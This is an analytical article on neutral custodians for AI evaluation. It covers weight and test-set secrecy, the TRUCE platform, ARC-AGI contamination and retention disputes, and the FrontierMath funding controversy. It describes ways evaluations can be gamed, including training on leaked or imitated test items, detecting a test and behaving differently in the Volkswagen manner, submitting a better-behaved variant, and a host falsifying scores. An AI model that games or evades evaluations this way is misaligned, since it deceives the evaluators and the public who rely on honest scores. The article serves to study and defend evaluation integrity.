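# Trusted custodians for confidential AI assets, and how they fail when rivals do not trust them

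## What a trusted custodian holds, and what it is trusted to do

A trusted custodian is an organisation that holds confidential property for several parties and uses it only in the ways they have agreed. The arrangement is much older than AI. Software companies deposit source code with an escrow agent, who keeps it sealed and gives it to a customer only if the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. In AI, the clearest case for a custodian is testing. A developer will not let its model leave its own servers, and an outside evaluator will not show the developer its test questions, because the developer could then train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. But the test can run only if the model and the questions are on the same computer.

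If the developer has published the model, the evaluator can download it and run the test privately. With a proprietary model, one side has to expose its asset to the other, and it is usually the evaluator. It sends its questions through the developer's API, a connection that lets outsiders query a model while the model stays on the developer's servers, and those servers receive every question in plain text. Developers hardly ever hand over the model to keep the questions private. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted frontier model to protect a benchmark. Some evaluators do get direct access for other work, such as probing a model's internal activations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer and are often its own employees.

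### The assets, and what their loss costs

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, explains why it ranks weights above a laboratory's other assets. Producing them takes data, engineering and a great deal of computing power. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several model generations old. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and knowledge of its architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two,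 of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The two were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Training data is the material from which a model learns. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give several reasons why developers guard it. Data built from human feedback is expensive to collect. A company that owns a social network or a video site can train on material that its rivals cannot get, and it loses that advantage if it shares the data. The data may also contain personal information that European data protection law restricts. Developers have a less flattering motive too, since keeping the data hidden makes them harder to sue for copyright infringement. A leak can therefore weaken the owner's competitive position, expose it to lawsuits, and harm people who appear in the data and never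 agreed to its deposit with a custodian.

Unpublished methods are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such advances halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike a stolen weight file, which gives the thief one working model immediately, a stolen training method is useless without the computers and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model the thief trains. Methods are also harder to protect, because someone can reveal one in a phone call. A custodian of weights may have to protect methods too, because whoever runs a developer's model also has to run the developer's inference code, the software that turns weights into answers, and that code may contain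 trade secrets.

A private test set is a set of questions that its owner withholds from developers so that they cannot train models on them. Once it leaks, it no longer measures what it was built to measure, and the only visible sign is that scores rise. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items, from 263 benchmarks, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by running their tests through interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on user input. After a leak, the owner has to pay people to write new questions. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions themselves may also be dangerous, so leaking them can do harm beyond invalidating the test.

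Evaluation records, meaning the methods, metrics and logs of a test, can be worth protecting even when the questions stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which knew the American emissions test procedure in enough detail to write software that detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it generally knows when an outsider is testing its model and controls the system throughout.

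### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne set out the conflict in the notation of sets. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information each has. They use "information" broadly, so that it covers access to a model or a dataset, and also assurances, for instance that nobody has logged a query. Each actor has

- a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ or $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other;
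- a required set, $R_M \subset I_E$ or $R_E \subset I_M$, which it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead.

A privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, that is, when the evaluator requires something that the model owner wants to keep private, or when the same holds with the actors exchanged. (The paper's explanation in words has the two actors the wrong way round at this point; the set definitions settle the meaning.) A mutual privacy problem exists when both intersections are non-empty:

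$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

Examples of the first intersection are easy to find. Evaluators can use a model's internals, a version of it without safeguards, and enough of the training data to check whether a good answer came from memory, and developers have reasons to keep all of these to themselves. The second takes more argument because, as Bucknall and colleagues concede, a developer has no obvious need to read the test questions. They answer that the developer does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and has decent security, and that the natural way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions. This requirement is weaker, since the developer might get that assurance some other way. In current practice this makes little difference, because an API exposes the questions to the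 developer whether or not the developer needs them.

The usual remedy is a promise, such as the "zero data retention" some developers offer, under which they agree not to store what a customer sends. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluators get these terms, or whether anyone could check that a developer was keeping to them. The team behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, responded by making a "semi-private" test set for models accessed through commercial APIs. OpenAI's o3 was tested on that set but had no access to the fully private one.

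For an ordinary benchmark, though, neither side has to know what the other is hiding. The evaluator wants a score, which a third party could compute from the two assets and share without handing over either asset. A third party can help less when the evaluator wants to study the model's internals or audit its training data, because the evaluator then wants to examine the private asset itself.

### Handing both assets to a neutral party

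Bucknall and colleagues describe, in a single paragraph, a neutral intermediary that would have full sight of the evaluation, verify what needs verifying, and disclose to each party only what that party should learn. This requires no technical advance. They identify a political difficulty, which is that the model owner would have to cede some control over how outsiders test its system. The intermediary would also need to be trustworthy and unbiased, but they don't say how to ensure this. Rajore and colleagues describe an engineering version, in which the third party hosts a computer that receives both the model and the questions and runs the test without encryption, so the host could read everything on it.

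The political difficulty looks worse because developers can refuse. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline without consequence. Under the API arrangement, it keeps its weights and can see the whole test. A custodian is a worse deal for the developer, whose consent the scheme needs. Bucknall and colleagues think a badly drafted legal duty to undergo evaluation could reverse the imbalance and leave developers' models seriously exposed, which is a reason to expect developers to resist compulsion too.

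### Five kinds of trust

Depositors rely on a custodian for secrecy, correct execution, neutrality, availability, and the return or deletion of what they deposited. A custodian can be excellent at one of these and very bad at another, so it is useful to distinguish them.

Secrecy means keeping each asset from the other depositor, from outsiders and from the custodian's own staff. Results can reveal an asset even when physical access is restricted. An evaluator who receives a model's probabilities for each next token, rather than just a final score, can use them to work out undisclosed facts about the model, such as the width of its internal layers. The depositors therefore have to agree on what may leave the custodian's computer as well as who may enter the building.

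Correct execution means that the custodian runs the deposited model on all of the questions and scores the answers as agreed. Trask and colleagues call this veracity and describe a dishonest failure, in which a computer's operator pretends to run the program a customer asked for, but runs another and sends back false results. An honest mistake does the same damage. In most of science another group could repeat the work, but here neither depositor can, because each has only half of what the experiment needs. The custodian also has to guard against cheating by a depositor, since a developer could submit a better-behaved version of its model than the one it sells.

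A custodian is neutral if it has no ownership, funding or other ties that favour one depositor. A custodian could keep every secret and run every test correctly but still be partial, because it decides who goes first, who may try again after a poor score, and which scores are published. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one frontier laboratory had tested 27 private variants of a model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and then published the top scorer. This selection made the ranking misleading without anyone needing to leak a secret.

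A custodian's users depend on it being available, which is easy to overlook. It can go offline, go bankrupt, come under a court order, or delay one depositor's request. A depositor that has kept its own copy loses only time, but an evaluator that needs a result before a model's release date may get it too late to be useful. Software escrow has a related problem. When a supplier goes bankrupt, its creditors may have a claim on the deposited source code and block the release that the escrow was meant to guarantee.

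When the work ends, the depositor wants its asset returned or deleted, and this is the hardest promise to check. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain the difficulty with a safe. If Alice locks a document in a safe and lends Bob the safe without the key, Bob can prove he has given up the document by returning the safe. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, he cannot prove that he has no other copy, because he could return or erase the file in front of her and keep a duplicate that is just as good as the original once the key is revealed.

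Companies issue certificates of destruction, but these provide only limited assurance. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the US standards institute NIST (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), concerns making the data on a medium infeasible to access "for a given level of effort". A certificate that one disk has been sanitized in this sense does not rule out a backup on another.

Broadbent and Islam propose a quantum scheme in which deletion can be proven, because nobody can in general copy a quantum state. The proof holds only if the recipient hands over the certificate of deletion before it gets the key, since a recipient with both the key and the encrypted data could read the contents and still produce a convincing certificate. A custodian that only stores a sealed deposit could meet that condition, but one that has to run a model could not, because it must open the deposit first.

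A contract does not fully protect the depositor. It can set a penalty for leaks, which may well make the custodian more careful. Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but they worry about inadvertent leaks, which a penalty deters only weakly. After a leak, the depositor has to discover it and then show that the copy came from the custodian and not from the depositor's own servers. If it succeeds, it gets money, but no court can make a rival forget a training method or make leaked test questions secret again. A small custodian holding the weights of several large laboratories also could not pay for the loss.

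### What pooling does to the risk

Depositing an asset usually means storing another copy of it alongside other depositors' assets. A small example shows how much this can affect a laboratory's exposure, using illustrative figures rather than estimates for any real laboratory.

Suppose that five laboratories each face a 5% chance per year that a thief takes their weights, and that the five chances are independent. Each laboratory then deposits a copy with the same custodian, which faces an independent 5% chance of its own, and a theft there takes all five copies. A given laboratory now escapes only if both places hold, so its yearly risk is

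$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.0975,$$

or 9.75%, up from 5%. Before the deposit, the chance that all five lost their weights in the same year was $0.05^5$, about 3 in 10 million. Afterwards it is about 5%, because a single theft is enough. The chance that at least one laboratory loses its weights moves much less, from about 23% to about 26%. So there are only slightly more bad years than before, but some of them are now far worse.

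The custodian's security affects the two risks very differently. If $q$ is the custodian's yearly chance of theft, one laboratory's risk is $1 - 0.95(1-q)$, and the chance of losing all five is very nearly $q$.

| Custodian's yearly chance of theft | One laboratory's risk | Chance that all five lose their weights |
|---|---|---|
| No custodian | 5% | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.5% (ten times better protected) | about 5.5% | about 0.5% |
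| 5% (the same as a laboratory) | 9.75% | about 5% |
| 20% (attracts more attacks) | 24% | about 20% |

A much better protected custodian almost removes the extra risk to each depositor. It cannot take that risk below 5%, since the laboratory can still lose its own copy, and the chance of a common loss stays thousands of times higher than it was. The last row is the most worrying because every new depositor adds to what a single break-in would yield, so $q$ may well grow with the number of clients unless spending on security grows too. An owner that can give up its own copy faces only the risk $q$, so a well-protected custodian leaves it safer than before. That could suit the owner of a test set, but a laboratory that has to run its model every day cannot give up its copy of the weights.

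The risk also depends on how long the custodian keeps the weights. If it holds them for one week and then deletes them, a 5% yearly chance shrinks to about 0.1%, and the laboratory's risk for the year is about 5.1%. Most of the danger in the example comes from keeping copies that nobody needs any longer, and the depositor cannot verify that the custodian has deleted them.

The figure of 3 in 10 million depends heavily on the assumption that the laboratories' losses are independent. Real laboratories share some software and suppliers, so their chance of losing everything together was already higher than that, and the true increase is smaller than the table shows. Each laboratory weighs the rise in its own risk, from 5% to 9.75%, against the value of the test. It does not count the simultaneous loss of five companies' models, which would matter a great deal to a government.

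### Enclaves, attestation and multi-party computation

Three technical devices aim to do part of a custodian's work while requiring less trust in the people who run it. One is a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, which is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an enclave, with a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. Trask and colleagues write that depositors must still trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off.

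Attestation lets a depositor check what software an enclave is running before sending it anything. The chip signs a report containing a fingerprint of the loaded software, and the depositor releases its asset only if the fingerprint matches the code it agreed to.

In secure multi-party computation, each party keeps its input on its own computer, so no shared machine is needed. The computers exchange random-looking messages until they arrive at the joint result, which is all that anyone learns. Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead as negligible for enclaves and far higher for this method, though they considered it tractable. Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if an attacker can do no more harm than if an imaginary, incorruptible custodian ran the computation.

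## TRUCE: a neutral host for private models and private tests

TRUCE ("trusted uncontaminated evaluation") is an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India. Since 2024 it has included working software for a custodian that takes in a private model and a private test and releases only a score. Rajore and colleagues built the platform to keep test questions out of training data. They also hoped that rival companies would let each other's models be evaluated on their in-house tests, which companies rarely share because a good test helps its owner build better models. The trials now look dated because the largest model used was Llama2-7B, which Meta published in 2023. TRUCE is still the clearest technical statement of what a neutral host does, partly because it also offers four methods that don't need one.

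### Five ways to run one test

The arrangements differ in where the model and the questions meet.

| Arrangement | Where the test runs | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | Developer's servers | Test owner and developer | Developer | The developer, by training on the questions or answering with another model |
| Trusted dataset owner | Test owner's computer | Test owner | Everyone, as the model is public | The test owner, by reporting a false score |
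| Trusted third party | Host's computer | Test owner and host | Developer and host | The host, by copying either asset or falsifying the result |
| Enclave | Sealed hardware at a host | Test owner | Developer | The chip's maker, or someone in its supply chain |
| Multi-party computation | Two linked computers, one for each owner | Test owner | Developer | Either owner, by departing from the agreed procedure |

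One option is for the test owner to trust the model owner and run the test through its API. The test owner sends only the questions and can keep the answer key, but a model owner with capable staff can write its own answers. Even an honest model owner may train on the questions by mistake, because it has trouble telling them apart from ordinary user traffic.

Trusting the dataset owner works only for models that anyone can download. Leaderboard readers must also take the owner's word for the score, because they cannot repeat the test without its questions.

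In the enclave arrangement, each owner encrypts its asset with the enclave's public key, so the asset can be read only inside the enclave. The test owner learns neither the model's weights nor its architecture. Both owners still rely on the chip. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, which describes a hybrid of enclaves and cryptography, warns that an attacker can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power draw or tapping its wiring, and that the chip's designer could have built in a back door.

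TRUCE uses software called EzPC for multi-party computation. Microsoft's *EzPC (Easy Secure Multi-party Computation)* gives the example of a hospital that wants to measure how accurate another hospital's model is on its own patients, when privacy rules forbid them to share either the model or the data. EzPC hides the weights and the data, but both sides must know the model's architecture, so a laboratory that treats its architecture as a trade secret would have to reveal it. The efficient versions also assume that participants are semi-honest, meaning that they may study every message they receive but run the agreed code faithfully. A company might not run the code faithfully when its product is about to get a public score.

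### One run on the host's computer

The third-party arrangement puts the most trust in a single organisation. A run goes as follows.

1. A model owner asks for a test on one of the listed datasets, or a dataset owner asks to test a model, and the run goes ahead only if the other side agrees. The host holds nothing yet, so it has nothing to steal. Whoever operates the platform could still favour a client by passing on its requests sooner.
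2. The platform's certificate authority signs a certificate that is valid for this run only. With it, the owners and the host prove their identities to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Anyone who controlled the authority could issue a second certificate to an impostor, and an owner might then upload its asset to the wrong machine.
3. Both owners upload to one virtual machine. The encryption protects the journey and ends there, so the host can now copy everything. For Llama2-7B, the model and the test together come to about 25.5 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.
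4. The machine runs the model on the questions, unencrypted. The host could swap the weights, drop questions, or keep the model's answers.
5. The platform publishes the result on a public leaderboard. The host could have changed it first.

The result itself is simple. If $M$ is the architecture, $w$ the weights, and $l_i$ the right answer to question $x_i$, then $z_i$ is 1 when $M(w, x_i) = l_i$ and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy over $t$ questions is

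$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i.$$

In a test of 5,153 questions, a host that changed 52 of the $z_i$ from 0 to 1 would raise the score by one percentage point, and neither owner could easily detect the change.

### What the protection costs

An enclave should stop the host from copying the uploads or tampering with the run. To measure how much time this adds, Rajore and colleagues timed three of the arrangements on four public models, each with a public dataset. They ran Llama2-7B on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a missing word from a long passage. The last two columns of the table give the ratios to the third party's time.

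| Model | Third party (seconds per sample) | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Enclave ratio | Multi-party ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1.18 | 965 |
| Airavata (Hindi language) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 1.02 | 1,461 |
| Llama2-7B (language) | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 1.01 | 232 |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 1.05 | 598 |

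For Llama2-7B, the enclave adds about 1% to the running time. The times are averages over ten samples. At those rates, all 5,153 questions would take about four and a half minutes on the third party's machine, three seconds more in an enclave, and seventeen and a half hours with multi-party computation.

The ratio of 232 depends heavily on the speed of the unprotected run. Judging by the uploads, Airavata is about the same size as Llama2-7B. It takes nearly the same time under multi-party computation, but its ratio is six times as high because its unprotected run was six times faster. The slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore be a few hundred times or well over a thousand, depending on how efficiently the unprotected run uses its hardware.

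Network traffic is a bigger obstacle than time. The third party and the enclave each receive the 25.5 GB once. In the multi-party run, the two computers exchange encrypted data for every question. The total for Llama2-7B is about 199,000 GB, roughly 7,800 times as much. Each question takes 38.6 GB, more than sending the entire model. The test machines had a 24-gigabit-per-second link. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the same test would take nine to eighteen days, depending on how evenly the traffic ran in the two directions.

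For a small model, even the cryptographic run finishes within a day. But each machine in the trials had a single Nvidia H100 processor, while a frontier model runs across many. The language samples were 100 tokens long, and a 2026 reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each of which needs another pass through the network. No one in the trials had a secret to lose or a reason to attack, so the figures measure computing overhead, not how well the protection holds up.

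*PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer cryptographic protocol that does not assume everyone follows the procedure. It lets a model's owner and a data seller compute how useful the data would be to the model. If a participant cheats, the protocol detects this and stops. It needs a trusted third party only for setup and preprocessing. The online part takes as little as 45 seconds for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. Llama2-7B has on the order of a thousand times as many parameters.

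Some of PrivaDE's speed comes from concessions that a frontier laboratory would probably reject. Only the first layers of the model run under full cryptography. The data seller receives the middle layers' weights in readable form and runs those layers, and the model's owner runs the rest. The owner can first substitute a smaller imitation of the model, which limits the exposure but would defeat the purpose of a capability test. Enclaves require no such concession, and they had their own pilot in 2026.

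### Checking a test that nobody may read

A developer whose model does badly on a secret test may suspect that the questions are faulty, and it cannot look. Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check. An auditor picks $\kappa$ questions at random, reads them, and passes the test only if all of them are sound. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones in a row would be below

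$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

The check requires the owner to show the auditor 100 questions. That is a small share of a test with several thousand questions, but many private tests are small. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 edition of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, has only 120 fully private tasks. The same level of assurance there would require showing the auditor about half of them.

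A dishonest test owner could also show the auditor good questions and then run bad ones. To prevent this, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each question before the audit, which hides the question but stops the owner from changing it later. The owner reveals only the questions that the auditor picks. At test time, it must also prove that the questions in use are the ones it committed to. If the two parties have no enclave or trusted host, this takes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side without revealing the questions. An enclave can instead open the commitments and compare them with the questions in use. A trusted host could do the same, since it sees all the questions anyway.

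### ARC-AGI without a custodian

The organisers of the 2024 ARC-AGI contest had no custodian to turn to when they made their semi-private set. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, they had private tasks for testing the entrants' programs, but many people also wanted to see how GPT-4o would do. Rather than send those tasks through OpenAI's API, the organisers offered the semi-private set as a second test with its own leaderboard.

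OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on that exposed set, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The contest uses the fully private tasks for its final scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the benchmark's newest version, reports that the winners of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24% with a model of 4 billion parameters. The best-protected questions are therefore used to test small models, while the models whose abilities matter most are tested on questions that may already have leaked.

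ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that maintains the benchmark, now requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests. It concedes that some semi-private tasks may still leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and tracks the gap between a model's scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This signal becomes less useful as models improve. Several 2026 models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and when both scores are that close to the maximum, the gap is small whether or not any tasks have leaked.

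The retention rule was first seriously tested in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that the company would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention terms, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model and offered to post results if it could test without handing over the questions.

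By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. It gave no score on ARC-AGI-3 and did not mention the terms. Its listing for the successor, Fable 5.2, had scores on all three. A change in how Anthropic stores data may have helped. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, customers objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic responded with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

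When a cloud company runs another firm's model, the model's owner can still influence the terms customers must accept. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude on Amazon's computers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers' prompts stayed inside Amazon's boundary for every earlier model, but that users of Fable 5 had to accept a setting that sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Anthropic, however, writes that data retained through Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud. On either account, Amazon's customers got worse terms because Anthropic wanted them, and a test owner could only accept those terms or not use the model there.

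Secrecy also protects a test less than it used to, because a developer can train a model on similar questions without seeing the real ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents similar puzzles and solves them, the solutions are checked automatically, and the model is trained on the reasoning that succeeded. The process can be repeated for millions of puzzles if necessary. The foundation believes that this has happened with both earlier versions of the benchmark, deliberately or not. It cites as evidence a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

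The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility about Claude Opus 5. The model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, against a previous record of 7.8%, but only tied with two other models on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by another author. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the Witness results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A custodian could not have settled the argument, because it can certify only that the developer never saw the actual questions.

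### An escrow that deletes everything

Rajore and colleagues' description of a run ends with the published score and includes no step in which the host deletes what it received. A proposal from an online forum discussion adds this step. Under the proposal, an organisation like an escrow company would have a highly secure computing cluster. The evaluator would send it a private test, and the developer would send it a copy of the model. The organisation would run the test, report the result, delete both deposits, and prove to each side that it had deleted them.

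That proof is the weak point, because an organisation that has to open both deposits cannot prove that it kept no copy. A secure cluster makes theft by outsiders harder but does not help a depositor who distrusts its operators. One participant in the discussion suggested severe non-disclosure agreements until the technology exists, which would leave depositors relying on a contract. Deletion is still useful without proof, because an honest host that deletes the deposits leaves nothing for a later intruder to steal.

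Even an honest host could not promise to delete everything. Anthropic deletes retained prompts after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. An escrow organisation could drop the exception for flagged material, but it would still have to keep whatever the law required. If two depositors went to court over a score, a judge might well order it to preserve files it had promised to destroy.

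Another objection in the discussion was that moving a frontier model to someone else's cluster would be a large engineering job, because developers build their infrastructure to suit their models. TRUCE's trials avoided this problem by using models that fit on one processor. The proposal's author had also imagined an international inspector who would set up the test inside the developer's own data centre and make sure that the logs and questions were gone afterwards. The weights would then stay with the developer, and no custodian would hold several laboratories' models at once. But the questions would be on machines that the developer designed and administers, and the inspector would have to find every log, cache and backup on a system that the developer knows far better, so the test owner would bear all the risk that something was not deleted.

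## FrontierMath: a test keeper funded by a company it tests

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced a test of advanced mathematics called FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and Epoch kept them unpublished. OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. The public learned this in stages, in December 2024 and January 2025. Nobody stole or leaked the problems, so the case shows the effect a loss of neutrality can have by itself.

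### What OpenAI's money bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms after contributors had complained. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them and can read the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising at the time. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but it cannot show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

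Under these terms, only OpenAI got FrontierMath's problems with their solutions, whereas every developer that takes ARC-AGI's semi-private test through its API receives the same questions. With both problems and solutions, a company can run the test whenever it likes, on small experimental models as well as finished ones, and keep whatever changes raise the score. OpenAI's rivals get a score from Epoch once a model is ready, which is much less useful for research.

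### How the funding came out

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%. OpenAI had run the test itself. About seven hours before the announcement, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company. Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the answers.

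An Epoch contractor complained the following month in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. The contractor believed most of them took this to mean that the questions and answers would stay fully private. The contractor added that some would have declined to work for an AI company had they known, and that others accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would ask of OpenAI.

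Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the discussion that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admits in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it disclosed the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. The mathematicians were in effect depositors, and they had no reason to ask about a sponsor they did not know existed.

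### A verbal promise

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had made a verbal promise not to train on the problems. He gave three reasons to trust it: OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as strongly held out, the company supported keeping a separate set of problems that it had not seen, and AI laboratories benefit from a test whose problems are not in their training data.

Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise, and people often train on test data without noticing. A reasonable reply in the discussion was that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk, though only if a whistleblower came forward.

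A more awkward objection was that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If researchers choose between two training methods by comparing FrontierMath scores, the test has shaped the model even though no problem entered the training data. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. One commenter found this plausible for o3 because little time had passed between the writing of the problems and the model's announcement, but that argument does not extend to later models.

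Epoch's own statements establish a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for the test, owned it, had a say in when the public would learn of its involvement, and announced a record score on the day the news came out. Neither Epoch nor its critics produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until running its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen.

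Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which scored lower than OpenAI's headline figure. BusinessGhana reports that Epoch's result matched a lower-bound score OpenAI had published in December, and that the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later set of 290, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or better supporting software. Given these differences, the lower score is poor evidence of cheating.

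### What the held-out problems can detect

A held-out set limits the damage when a funder can see the rest of a test. The keeper runs the funder's model on both parts and compares the scores. If the two parts are equally hard and the model has trained on neither, the scores should differ only by chance. A much higher score on the part the funder could see would suggest the model had trained on it.

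When OpenAI announced o3, this check was not yet possible. Besiroglu's reply in January referred to a held-out set as though it existed, while Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing one. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the finished set would fall short of what Glazer had described, because OpenAI would own and see the 50 problem statements and only the solutions would be secret. His objection has merit, because if OpenAI wrote its own answers to those problems and trained on them, its score would rise on both the held-out set and the rest of the benchmark, and Epoch would not see the gap it was looking for.

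Tier 4 was better protected than the original 300 problems, which make up Tiers 1–3. It is an extra set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned and that Epoch began using in 2025. Epoch made two of them public, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. Of the original 300, Epoch made ten public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private ones and the solutions to 237, which leaves 53 withheld.

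Epoch AI has published the comparison several times, including for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro figures count problems the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
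| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row has a gap in the suspicious direction, and Epoch AI reports that it is not statistically significant. A short calculation shows how large a gap would have to be. The model solved half of the problems overall, so if the two parts were equally hard, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be

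$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{237} + \frac{1}{53}\right)} \approx 0.076,$$

or 7.6 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap counts as significant only if it exceeds about twice that, which is 15 points. Chance would produce a gap of at least ten points, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in five. The result is therefore compatible with no advantage at all, and also with a true advantage of 25 points.

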